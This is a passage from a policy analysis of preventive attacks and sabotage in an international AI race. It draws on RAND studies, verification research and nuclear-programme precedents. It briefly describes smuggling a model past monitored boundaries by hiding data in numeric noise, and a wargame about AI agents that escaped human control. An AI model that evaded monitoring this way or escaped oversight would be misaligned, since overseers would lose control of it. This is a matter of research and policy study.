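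None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, including reliable meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says such tools may take several years to develop and deploy. It suggests that the US government could speed this up by giving Nvidia a defence contract and requiring the company to prioritise the work.

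### Weapons that can only defend

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986 that better technology might allow "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. A leader armed with these could protect itself but not strike first. Nuclear powers already fit some of their bombs with locks that prevent unauthorised use, although these restrain individual officers and not the government.

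Patell and Guest write that rivals would have to confirm that each weapon really was a shield and that the leader was not building unrestricted replacements. Shields would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, since the leader could otherwise attack with its other weapons. They would also have to be impossible for either side to fool. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while a rival might jam the sensors so that the weapons stayed locked during a real attack. Each government would push for rules that it secretly knew how to get around.

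A simpler restriction would be easier to check. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a certain country's airspace, which would depend only on its location and not on who started the war. The restriction need not be perfect. If the leader's weapons would probably work in defence and probably fail in a first strike, the leader would find an attack much less attractive.

Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone controlled by a language model that can distinguish attack from defence and refuses to attack. They call this one of their most speculative ideas. The distinction is hard to define, because a country defending itself may want to destroy missile launchers on enemy soil. The leader might also replace the drone's chip with an unrestricted one when war began.

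*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the chance of verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons in general as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. One obstacle is that armies do not want inspectors to learn how their weapons work.

### What rivals could check

For any guarantee about AI, rivals need to establish that the powerful AI systems they know about are safe for them and that there are no others they don't know about. Patell and Guest take these two requirements from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

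An inspector walking through a data centre cannot tell whether it has run a forbidden computation, because the computation leaves no physical trace. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Under their scheme, the leader's data centre would record sealed digital fingerprints of its code and data. A second data centre, on neutral territory and inspected by both sides, would later check those records against the rules without revealing the contents. Cameras and other sensors could detect tampering with the machines.

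A monitored boundary around the data centre would make it hard to smuggle a model out unnoticed. Harack and colleagues warn that the boundary could still be evaded, since the operator might hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise. They also note that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a capable state's hackers. This could discourage the leader from cooperating, because equipment installed to reassure rivals might help them steal its methods.

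Finding secret systems requires keeping track of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the task of locating chips from that of proving that known chips are not running a large training run. It also considers how to show that a model's test results are authentic. Even if all of this succeeded, a leader could still betray its rival using a model it had already trained and tested openly.

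*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how governments could monitor specialised AI chips, but leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. It also considers only whether the methods are technically feasible, and not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that might lead a government to refuse inspections even if it accepted that they would work.

Engineers have begun to build prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by Amodo, a hardware firm working in the field, describes a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips that would check declared computing work by repeating it. Another company, Lucid Computing, has let a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment, and the team will publish the failures as well as the successes. These tests should show whether the methods survive a determined opponent, but the pilot's single rack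 is far smaller than the data centres an agreement would cover.

Chinese and Western researchers are also working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and finds that the methods vary in maturity. The two governments now have a place to discuss these methods. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in September. Patell and Guest think regular talks would also help the leader learn whether its rivals believe its promises, which it might otherwise find out only when they attacked.

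Timing may be the biggest obstacle. If the leader expects to finish its system within a year, as in the example at the start, a method that needs five years of work will be ready too late to reassure anyone. To have the method in time, governments would have to pay for that work before they were sure they needed it.

### The price of binding

A leader that makes its pledge impossible to break also loses the ability to correct it. Patell and Guest note that being able to change an AI's goals is often considered essential for preventing accidents, and a guarantee that lasted through every later system would deliberately suppress that ability. If the developers defined sovereignty badly, they could not fix the definition. A leader bound never to interfere abroad might be unable to stop another country's laboratory from building something that endangered everyone. The same technique could lock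 in the wishes of a dictator.

Once the leader can bind itself, rivals may demand more than a modest pledge to respect their survival. For example, they could threaten to attack unless the leader also bound itself to stay out of a regional dispute.

The game gives a rough limit on how much a restrained leader should sacrifice to bind itself. If an attack is otherwise certain and would reduce its payoff by 20, the leader gains from any binding measure that reduces its payoff by less than 20. If the chance of an attack is only one in four, the limit falls to 5. This may explain why governments show so little interest in drastic measures. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept their more speculative measures today, and that it is far from obvious it should. But they see restraint as serving the leader's own interests, not as a favour to rivals. During the Cold War,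 the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war, because it wanted to avoid one.

### How binding the pledge has to be

Patell and Guest think it would be hard to make a credible promise to a rival that is very confident the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. It might be possible with a major political effort and technical breakthroughs. Real rivals are likely to be unsure about both points, and Patell and Guest think restraint could then be particularly effective. They recommend combining several measures, since none is likely to be enough alone.

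Combining safeguards works well only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive, and the leader adopts three safeguards, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of preventing betrayal. The chance of betrayal falls to about 4 per cent. But suppose an aggressive leader also has an 80 per cent chance of secretly building a new AI that escapes all three. The chance of betrayal is then about 25 per cent, and a rival that was sure of the leader's coming dominance would attack. If inspections cut the 80 per cent chance to 60 per cent, the chance of betrayal would fall to 19.5 per cent, just low enough for the rival to wait.

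## When sabotage or attack would pay for a rival

A leader that cannot make its pledge binding may still be safe if its rivals would not gain by attacking. In Patell and Guest's game, an attack always stops the leader's project, but a real attack might fail, cause only a short delay or bring heavy retaliation.

### An attack that may fail

Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, and suppose that a failed attack leaves the betrayal probability, b, unchanged. The rival pays the cost of attacking, c, either way. If the attack succeeds, the rival has nothing more to fear from the project. If it fails, the rival still faces its original expected loss of b times L. Attacking is therefore worth

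−c − (1 − s)bL

Waiting is worth −bL, so attacking is better when

s × b × L > c

This condition is a simplified extension of Patell and Guest's game, not a result from their study. It treats success as all or nothing and assumes a government can estimate its probability of success.

With c at 20 and L at 100, a rival that is sure to succeed attacks once b passes 20 per cent. If its chance of success is only 30 per cent, b has to exceed 67 per cent. If retaliation raises c to 50, an attack with a 30 per cent chance of success is never worthwhile, even for a rival that is certain of betrayal. The table gives the value of b above which an attack is worthwhile when L is 100.

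| Chance of success (s) | Cost of 5 | Cost of 20 | Cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 8% | 33% | 83% |
| 30% | 17% | 67% | Never |
| 10% | 50% | Never | Never |

These figures assume that the leader will become dominant if nobody interferes. If a rival puts the chance of dominance at 50 per cent, every threshold doubles. An attack that costs 20 and has a 30 per cent chance of success is then never worthwhile.

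Sabotage that seldom works can still be attractive if its cost is low enough. Suppose sabotage costs a rival 5 and works 10 per cent of the time, while bombing costs 50 and works 60 per cent of the time. Sabotage is worth trying once b passes 50 per cent, and it remains the better choice until b reaches 90 per cent. A government that was slowly becoming more afraid would therefore turn to sabotage long before it preferred bombing. It could also try more than once. Ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, although in practice the leader would learn from the early ones.

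### What a success or a failure changes

Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the leader can buy more, its researchers may survive, and it may have copies of its models elsewhere. A successful attack might therefore only delay the leader's dominance, and delay alone is worth little to the rival. Suppose the rival counts a loss next year as 90 per cent as bad as the same loss today. A two-year delay then reduces a certain loss of 100 to 81. This saves the rival 19, which is less than the 20 it loses by attacking.

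A delay is worth more if the rival can use it to catch up, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate. Suppose the rival has an even chance of preventing the loss in one of these ways. If an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success and a cost of 20, the threshold for b is 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if a successful attack ended the project for good.

A rival that overtakes the leader also risks being attacked itself. In the example at the start, the leader was a year from finishing and the rival was eighteen months behind. Delaying the leader by two years would put the rival six months ahead. The former leader would then have its own reason to attack, as well as a grievance.

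A failed attack can also make the leader more hostile, and the leader might hide its project or hurry to finish it. Suppose the added hostility raises b by 10 percentage points. An attack with a 30 per cent chance of success has a 70 per cent chance of failing, so this adds 7 to the rival's expected loss from attacking and raises the threshold from 67 to 90 per cent. But if a narrow escape frightened the leader into concessions that lowered b by 10 points, the threshold would fall to 43 per cent, so a rival that expected concessions would be more willing to try an attack that would probably fail.

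### How likely a preventive war is

The most detailed assessment of these incentives comes from Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American policy research organisation. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, leave aside whether AGI is technically close and ask what rapid progress towards it would mean for relations between states. They identify four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists as follows:

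- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the other side seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the other side is stronger

These correspond closely to the terms of the attack condition. The expected shift determines L and the chance of dominance. The effectiveness of a strategy is s, and its cost is c. A government that thinks conflict is inevitable has a b close to 100 per cent, and an old quarrel over territory could raise b before AI has changed anything.

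The first variable depends partly on how quickly AI spreads through an economy and its armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that is behind may believe it has time to catch up. As Clark reports, the RAND study finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect whoever gets it first to keep those gains.

Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. One reason may be that leaders would have to believe four things at once: that AGI will shift power irreversibly, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of an enemy set on destroying them, that force can prevent it, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war. If each belief had an independent 50 per cent chance of taking hold, the chance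 of all four doing so would be about 6 per cent. But the beliefs are probably linked, because a government convinced that AI will soon be all-powerful may also be more inclined to think the worst of the country building it.

The original paper compared the likelihood of different preventive wars. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks, which also include limited strikes that never become wars. Its low estimate still applies to war, so it does not show how common sabotage might be. Root (2026), also from RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so a state that stopped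 its sabotage while the other continued would only hurt itself. The situation becomes worse when the model includes wonder weapons and preemptive strikes.

### What the leader can do to make attack less attractive

In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Karl Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack into protection, threats of punishment and reassurance. In the attack condition, protection lowers s, threats of punishment raise c and reassurance lowers b.

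Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development over many hardened data centres, so that the project could survive the loss of any one. If this cut an attacker's chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent, the threshold for an attack costing 20 would rise from 33 to 67 per cent. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make this kind of resilience the centre of a national strategy. They want the United States to make sure it can survive whatever course AI takes, rather than concentrate on winning the race or restrict its pace.

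Dispersing the leader's data centres would take years, and a rival could watch it happening. A government that expects an attack's chance of success to fall from 60 to 30 per cent has more reason to attack before the new sites are ready. The leader could reduce this risk by dispersing its data centres early, while its project still looks too weak to be worth attacking.

The leader can retaliate only if it knows who attacked. The source of a missile strike would be obvious, but whoever carried out a cyberattack or sabotage might stay hidden. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 50 on an identified attacker, but the leader has only a 20 per cent chance of identifying it. The attacker's expected loss is then 10. To raise it to 20, the leader would have to double either the severity of its response or its chance of identifying the attacker.

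A leader could also blame the wrong country. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes an exercise, "Robot Insurgency", in which players act as senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that have escaped human control. According to the report, the players needed above all to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. In a real crisis, a leader already expecting sabotage might mistake the failure of its own AI for a rival's attack.

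### Why the leader might be the one to attack

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, so the attacker would be the leader. This fits Fearon's model, because a state with a monopoly becomes the declining side once others start to catch up. The follower may promise not to misuse its own AGI, but the leader has as little reason to trust that promise as the follower had to trust the leader's.

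The leader would also be in a better position to attack than its rival. Before anyone has AGI, a rival that wanted to stop the leader would have to strike a powerful country because of a danger that nobody has yet seen. Once the leader has AGI, it knows from experience what the technology can do, and it may be able to use AGI to find the rival's laboratories, break into their networks and limit the damage from retaliation.

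Suppose that before AGI exists, the rival could attack the leader's project at a cost of 50, with a 30 per cent chance of success. Even with 100 at stake, the attack would save the rival at most 30 on average, so it does better not to attack. Suppose also that the leader could later attack the rival's project at a cost of 10, with a 70 per cent chance of success, and would lose 40 if the rival got AGI and used it against the leader. The leader does better to attack if it thinks the chance of that loss is above about 36 per cent, even though it has much less at stake than the rival did.

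The finding is only about relative likelihood. If the follower could still destroy the leader's cities, as Fearon expects, open war would still be enormously destructive, and even a leader with AGI would probably limit itself to covert sabotage.

A leader's pledge to share the benefits of its AI with every country may not protect followers from attack. The leader could keep that pledge and still insist on being the only one to have the AI. It might attack another laboratory, believing that it was saving humanity from a careless competitor. Followers would therefore want the pledge to protect their own projects as well as their share of the benefits.

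Some American analysts already want the government to plan for attacks on foreign projects. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options for stopping China from reaching AGI first, including preventive strikes on data centres. He accepts that the United States is some months ahead, but thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough in a field such as robotics. At a launch event he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

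According to the French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, objects that it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. The Chinese-language report *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (华侨网, 2026) quotes this criticism and presents the proposal as evidence of dangerous intentions in Washington, but also notes that a think tank's report is not government policy. Even so, open discussion of strikes may raise the Chinese government's estimate of b while the United States is still only planning.

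### Whether speed makes an early attack likelier

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more worried than Burdette and Demelash. In *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, his September 2025 essay in the Perry World House and RAND volume, he argues that the usual reasons for thinking such a war unlikely are weaker for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a fairly stable balance only after years of work on deterrence theory, talks between their militaries and confidence-building measures. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it regularly does in competition between companies. A government might strike on incomplete information because it believed a point of no return was very close.

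A deadline can strongly affect whether a rival attacks. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader will become dominant and turn on it, in which case it would lose 100. Attacking would certainly stop the project, but the rival would lose 20 by doing so. If it has to decide today, it attacks, because waiting would mean an average loss of 30. If it could instead wait six months, learn whether the leader will turn on it, and still attack then, it would need to attack in only 30 per cent of cases. Its average loss would fall to 6, making waiting much the better choice. Rapid progress can therefore cause an attack by taking away the time to find out whether the attack is necessary.

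Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also argued that competition encourages suspicion. AI companies often distrust one another, and some define themselves as the safer or more open alternative to a competitor. States would have even more reason to assume the worst, because the same AI can have both civilian and military uses.

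Speed also affects what happens after an attack. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious damage before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Hotlines and diplomats might be too slow to stop it. A saboteur could expect a mild response and instead set off an exchange that neither government had chosen. This risk would make a rival more reluctant to attack only if the rival recognized it and included it in c.

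Sarah Kreps, whose chapter comes just before Brundage's, agrees that uncertainty can make it seem rational to strike early. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Her case for a faster race works only if states can see what others are doing, and she assumes they can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. If competition leads companies and states to hide these, a fast race would create the short deadlines that worry Brundage and also the uncertainty that Kreps says can make an early strike seem rational.

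Uncertainty could also restrain a rival. According to the abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, doubts about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but they might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much leaders would lose by attacking.

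Brundage and the RAND study reach different conclusions, but in both, the danger is greater if AI progresses fast and leaders believe that the first to succeed will gain a lasting advantage. They differ mainly over how likely those conditions are to arise, and whether fear of a wider war would still hold governments back.

### What officials are told

Because the risk depends so heavily on beliefs, explaining the power of advanced AI to officials could make an attack more likely. Clark sees this as a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can tell governments how much the technology may change the world, which could persuade some to consider force, or they can say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark thinks the RAND findings leave the case for informing governments open to doubt, though most people would strongly dislike keeping them uninformed.

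RAND's crisis exercises give some evidence about how officials might react. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that his colleagues had run nine scenarios 52 times over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player-hours from policymakers, researchers and people in industry. Each exercise lasts two hours and is meant to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what they will do. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has now run hundreds of simulations.

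*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players advise the American president after receiving intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, an American company says it has passed a threshold that it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players must judge whether both claims are true and whether getting AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

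Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that might help American AI at the risk of destabilising relations with China. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

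These results suggest that officials' choices depend on which facts they hear. A briefing on military advantage alone might push them towards confrontation, while one that also explained how the winner could lose control of its AI would give them a reason to restrain both sides. But the players knew that nobody would die from their choices. They also played the American side, so the exercises reveal little about how a government in Beijing would respond to an American lead.

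That government would probably form its own view in any case. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely, using capable intelligence services that face few obstacles to learning about technical progress inside American projects. Silence from the US government would therefore do little to keep China's government ignorant. But according to IAPS, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. They might see American progress and still not feel threatened. If they changed their minds only when the leading project was close to success, they would have very little time to choose a response.

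### Nuclear states, weaker states and companies

A state with nuclear weapons has the most ways to act against the leader. It can spy, carry out cyberattacks, send agents or use conventional missiles. Its nuclear forces discourage the leader from invading in response, which makes limited sabotage less risky. It may also have the most to lose, because the leader's success could take away that nuclear protection.

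A weaker state could also lose its independence, but its attacks are more likely to fail and it cannot deter a severe response. It may still be able to hit data centres outside the leader's territory. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was already fighting, so the strikes added less to its risks than they would have for a state at peace, which would have been starting a war.

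Some weaker states have peaceful ways to hinder an AI project that stronger states lack. Brundage points out that American companies such as Nvidia depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands to produce most advanced AI chips. Governments in those places could restrict supplies to a project they feared, though all three rely on American protection and might suffer badly for doing so.

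Weaker states may also leave the attack to others. Suppose three countries each face a 15 per cent chance of losing 100, and any one of them could certainly stop the project but would lose 20 by doing so. Stopping it would spare the three an expected loss of 45 in total but only 15 each, so none attacks unless the others bear part of the loss of 20. A larger number of frightened countries does not necessarily make the leader safer, however, because a single government with a much greater fear of betrayal, or much less to lose, could attack alone and leave the others to face the consequences.

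A competing company has no army, but it can sue the leader, lobby for rules that slow it down, hire its researchers, or copy or steal its work. Brundage cites reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. Theft may not require a break-in. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that America's adversaries can use distillation to extract much of what they need from the publicly released models on which US military systems rely. Competing companies can do the same, though they risk losing access to the models or being sued.

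Copying and hiring differ from bombing because they help the rival even if they do not slow the leader. If g is what the rival gains for its own project, these methods pay when

s × b × L + g > c

If a company spends 5 to hire a research team worth 8 to its own project, it gains 3 even if it has no fear of the leader. Companies will therefore poach staff and copy each other's methods regardless of what anyone has pledged, and a leader should be slow to interpret this as the first stage of an attack.

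A rival company usually has less at stake than a rival state. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and they may also own part of the leader. If the rival and the leader are companies in the same country, a court can enforce agreements between them, which no outside authority can do for states. This makes the commitment problem milder, at least until the leader becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts or persuade the government to change the law.

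A company can also try to get its government to act. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have developed since 2019, in which people play executives of rival companies and government leaders in a race for advanced AI. Governments that fall behind sometimes take military action against the leading country. Real executives advise governments on how powerful AI is likely to become and how far ahead a foreign competitor is. Their companies could gain a great deal if a war destroyed that competitor's data centres, while most of the harm and expense fell on soldiers and taxpayers. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a government that relied on these executives' advice could acquire a bias towards fighting, even if its own leaders had nothing to gain.

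## What preventive attacks on weapons programmes show

The closest precedent for an attack on a leading AI project is an attack on a nuclear weapons programme. In both cases, one state sees another building something that could change what each could win by fighting, and the first state has perhaps a few years to respond. The nuclear record covers more than eighty years, so researchers can use it to test claims about AI that otherwise rest on models and crisis games.

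### Whether expected shifts lead to war

Leaders act on the power they expect others to have, so in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's chance of winning a future war. When the forecast for one state rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This supports Fearon's mechanism, although the forecast is only a proxy for what a government believed at the time.

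A laboratory experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang, *Preventive Wars* (2022), supports this. One player made an offer in each of two stages, and the other could accept it or fight. Between the stages, the player making the offers became more likely to win a fight. Players fought fewer preventive wars when this shift was smaller. In the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. An AI breakthrough that might, but probably wouldn't, disarm a rival is a shift of this kind.

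The rising state's starting position may also matter. A Harvard research poster, *Power Asymmetries and Preventive War*, predicts that a declining state is more likely to start a preventive conflict when the rising state is weak to begin with, and sets out a test on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, reaches the same conclusion by rearranging Powell's condition for war. As before, let R be what the rising side could secure by force, and let S be the bargaining surplus, which is what both sides save by not fighting. The declining side attacks if

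d × [R(next) − R(now)] > (1 − d) × R(now) + S

For a shift of a given size, this condition is harder to satisfy when R(now) is larger. A rising state that is already strong has more to concede now, so it can compensate the other side better.

In the running example, d is 0.9 and war inflicts a loss of 0.4 on each side. A rise in the chance of victory from 10 to 20 per cent leads to war because 0.90 is more than 0.86, but a rise from 70 to 80 per cent does not, because 0.90 is less than 1.46. The United States is closer to the second case, since it is already stronger than nearly every rival. A jump from 70 to 95 per cent, however, would raise the left side of the inequality to 2.25, above 1.46, and the declining side would attack.

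### Which nuclear programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Three factors made this more likely: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and divergent foreign policy interests. The coefficient for past conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result.

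The study found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that worries about international condemnation seemed to make no difference. In the attack condition, that would mean a large threat matters far more than c, the cost of attacking. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* gives several examples that suggest otherwise. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation. In 1994 the United States decided against bombing North Korea partly because officials thought the military costs were too high. When Israel asked President Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007, he thought the Air Force could easily destroy it but refused because of the likely "blowback". Perhaps fear of the consequences does little to stop governments from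 planning attacks but often stops them from carrying them out.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Only a handful of the bombings took place outside an ongoing war. All the strikes hit undemocratic countries, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built the bomb or considered it. On this record, a Chinese AI project would be a more likely target than an American one. The pattern is weaker for plans than for attacks. During the crisis of 1967, for example, Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, the main nuclear facility in democratic Israel.

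### Programmes that outsiders cannot see clearly

The strongest rationalist account of a mistaken preventive war is Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq, in which a state arms because its opponent might not notice. An opponent can then attack without any evidence of a weapon programme, as the numbers used earlier illustrate. Suppose that attacking would do a government 20 units of harm and a hostile state's new weapon would do it 100, so attacking is the better choice if the chance that the programme exists is above 20 per cent. The government initially puts that chance at 60 per cent, and its spies would detect a real programme 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 23 per cent and the government attacks. There would be no programme in 77 per cent of such cases. If its spies could detect 90 per cent of real programmes, finding nothing would lower the chance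 to 13 per cent, and the government would wait.

Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a nuclear weapons programme that an opposing state knows about but cannot follow closely. The programme must pass through an early stage and a final stage, each of unpredictable length. The opposing state occasionally learns which stage the programme is in. It can wait if the programme is in the early stage, but it attacks if it learns that the programme is in the final stage. The longer it goes without new information, the more it suspects that the final stage has begun, and it may eventually attack without knowing whether it has.

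The table applies Bas and Coe's formula to a hypothetical programme with a 20 per cent chance each year of reaching the final stage. It covers a slow final stage, with a 20 per cent chance of success each year, and a fast one, with a 40 per cent chance.

| Years without news | Chance it is in a slow final stage | Chance it is in a fast final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
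| 5 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 67% | 36% |

Suspicion that a programme has reached the final stage keeps rising towards certainty if that stage is slow, but never passes 37.5 per cent if it is fast, because a programme that had reached it long ago would probably have produced a bomb by now. This reasoning depends on Bas and Coe's assumption that everyone would know at once if the bomb were finished. A company could finish a powerful AI system and keep it for internal use, so its rivals would have much less reason to be reassured if none appeared.

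Even so, a faster final stage usually makes the observer attack sooner, because each year of waiting becomes riskier. In the model, the observer often attacks so much earlier that the programme is less likely to succeed than it would be with a slow final stage. An intelligence explosion would be a very fast final stage in AI development, so a rival that expected one might want to attack while the leader's systems were still fairly ordinary.

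Better monitoring makes mistaken wars less likely, but it can also help a weapons programme succeed. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that an observer who learns that a programme has made little progress may relax, which gives the programme time to finish. Inspections of AI data centres could have the same effect if they reported progress without limiting it.

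The same article tests the theory on 219 peacetime cases. States attacked in about 6 per cent of cases when the weapons programme seemed less than four years from success, and in 1.9 per cent when it seemed further away. They were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The difference in actual attacks is less certain, since those percentages imply at most thirteen attacks. Another limitation is that most estimates of how close a programme was to success came from American intelligence, although the likely attacker was often another country.

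Israel's two best-known strikes do not fit the prediction that states wait. Bas and Coe themselves classify Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 as clearly at an early stage, since neither country had finished building a suitable reactor. According to Fuhrmann, each programme depended on one main facility, so a single raid could delay it. This may be why Israel struck early. If it had waited for clearer evidence, it might have faced several sites, or a working reactor that would spread radiation if bombed.

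### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was the rising power. In 1946 the American government offered to give up its bombs once an international system of inspection and control was working. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory first and trust the Americans to disarm afterwards. It wanted the bombs banned before any inspections, and the talks failed.

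The United States did not attack. It had few bombs in the first years after the war, and a Soviet army in central Europe could have overrun American allies. The United States also misjudged how long it had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. In Bas and Coe's terms, the observer was still waiting when the programme succeeded. Fuhrmann notes that some prominent Americans kept calling for a preventive strike during the 1950s, although the Soviet Union could by then strike back.

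China was the rising power in the early 1960s. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. They decided against both, partly because they expected the military consequences to be too severe. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Nothing bound China to that promise, but the United States did not need to rely on it because its own arsenal was vastly larger.

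Both programmes belonged to hostile dictatorships, and American forces could have reached the sites. The United States also survived the power shifts its officials had feared, although nobody knows how close it came to disaster. These two precedents most resemble a contest between great powers over AI, and both support Burdette and Demelash's estimate that preventive war is unlikely.

### Iraq's reactor

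Iraq in the late 1970s was a weaker target. France had supplied its Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes only, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the right to inspect it. Israel did not trust these safeguards. In 1977 it suggested a joint attack to Iran, which was not interested. Iranian jets bombed the reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but caused only minor damage. Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust.

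The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and many governments condemned it. Whether it slowed Iraq's weapons programme is still disputed. Some argue that it destroyed the centre of the programme, and Bas and Coe treat Iraq as having to start again from the early stage. Others argue that the reactor was a poor way to make bombs while French technicians and inspectors were watching it, and that the raid persuaded Saddam to begin a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Both views may be partly right, since the raid closed a route that outsiders could see and Iraq then put more money and people into a secret one.

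By 1991 that secret effort was so advanced that Bas and Coe assume Iraq would have got the bomb if the Gulf War had not interrupted it. American bombing during that war missed some nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. The 1981 raid, which had seemed a complete success, had therefore delayed the danger by perhaps a decade at most, and Iraq's next programme was harder to find.

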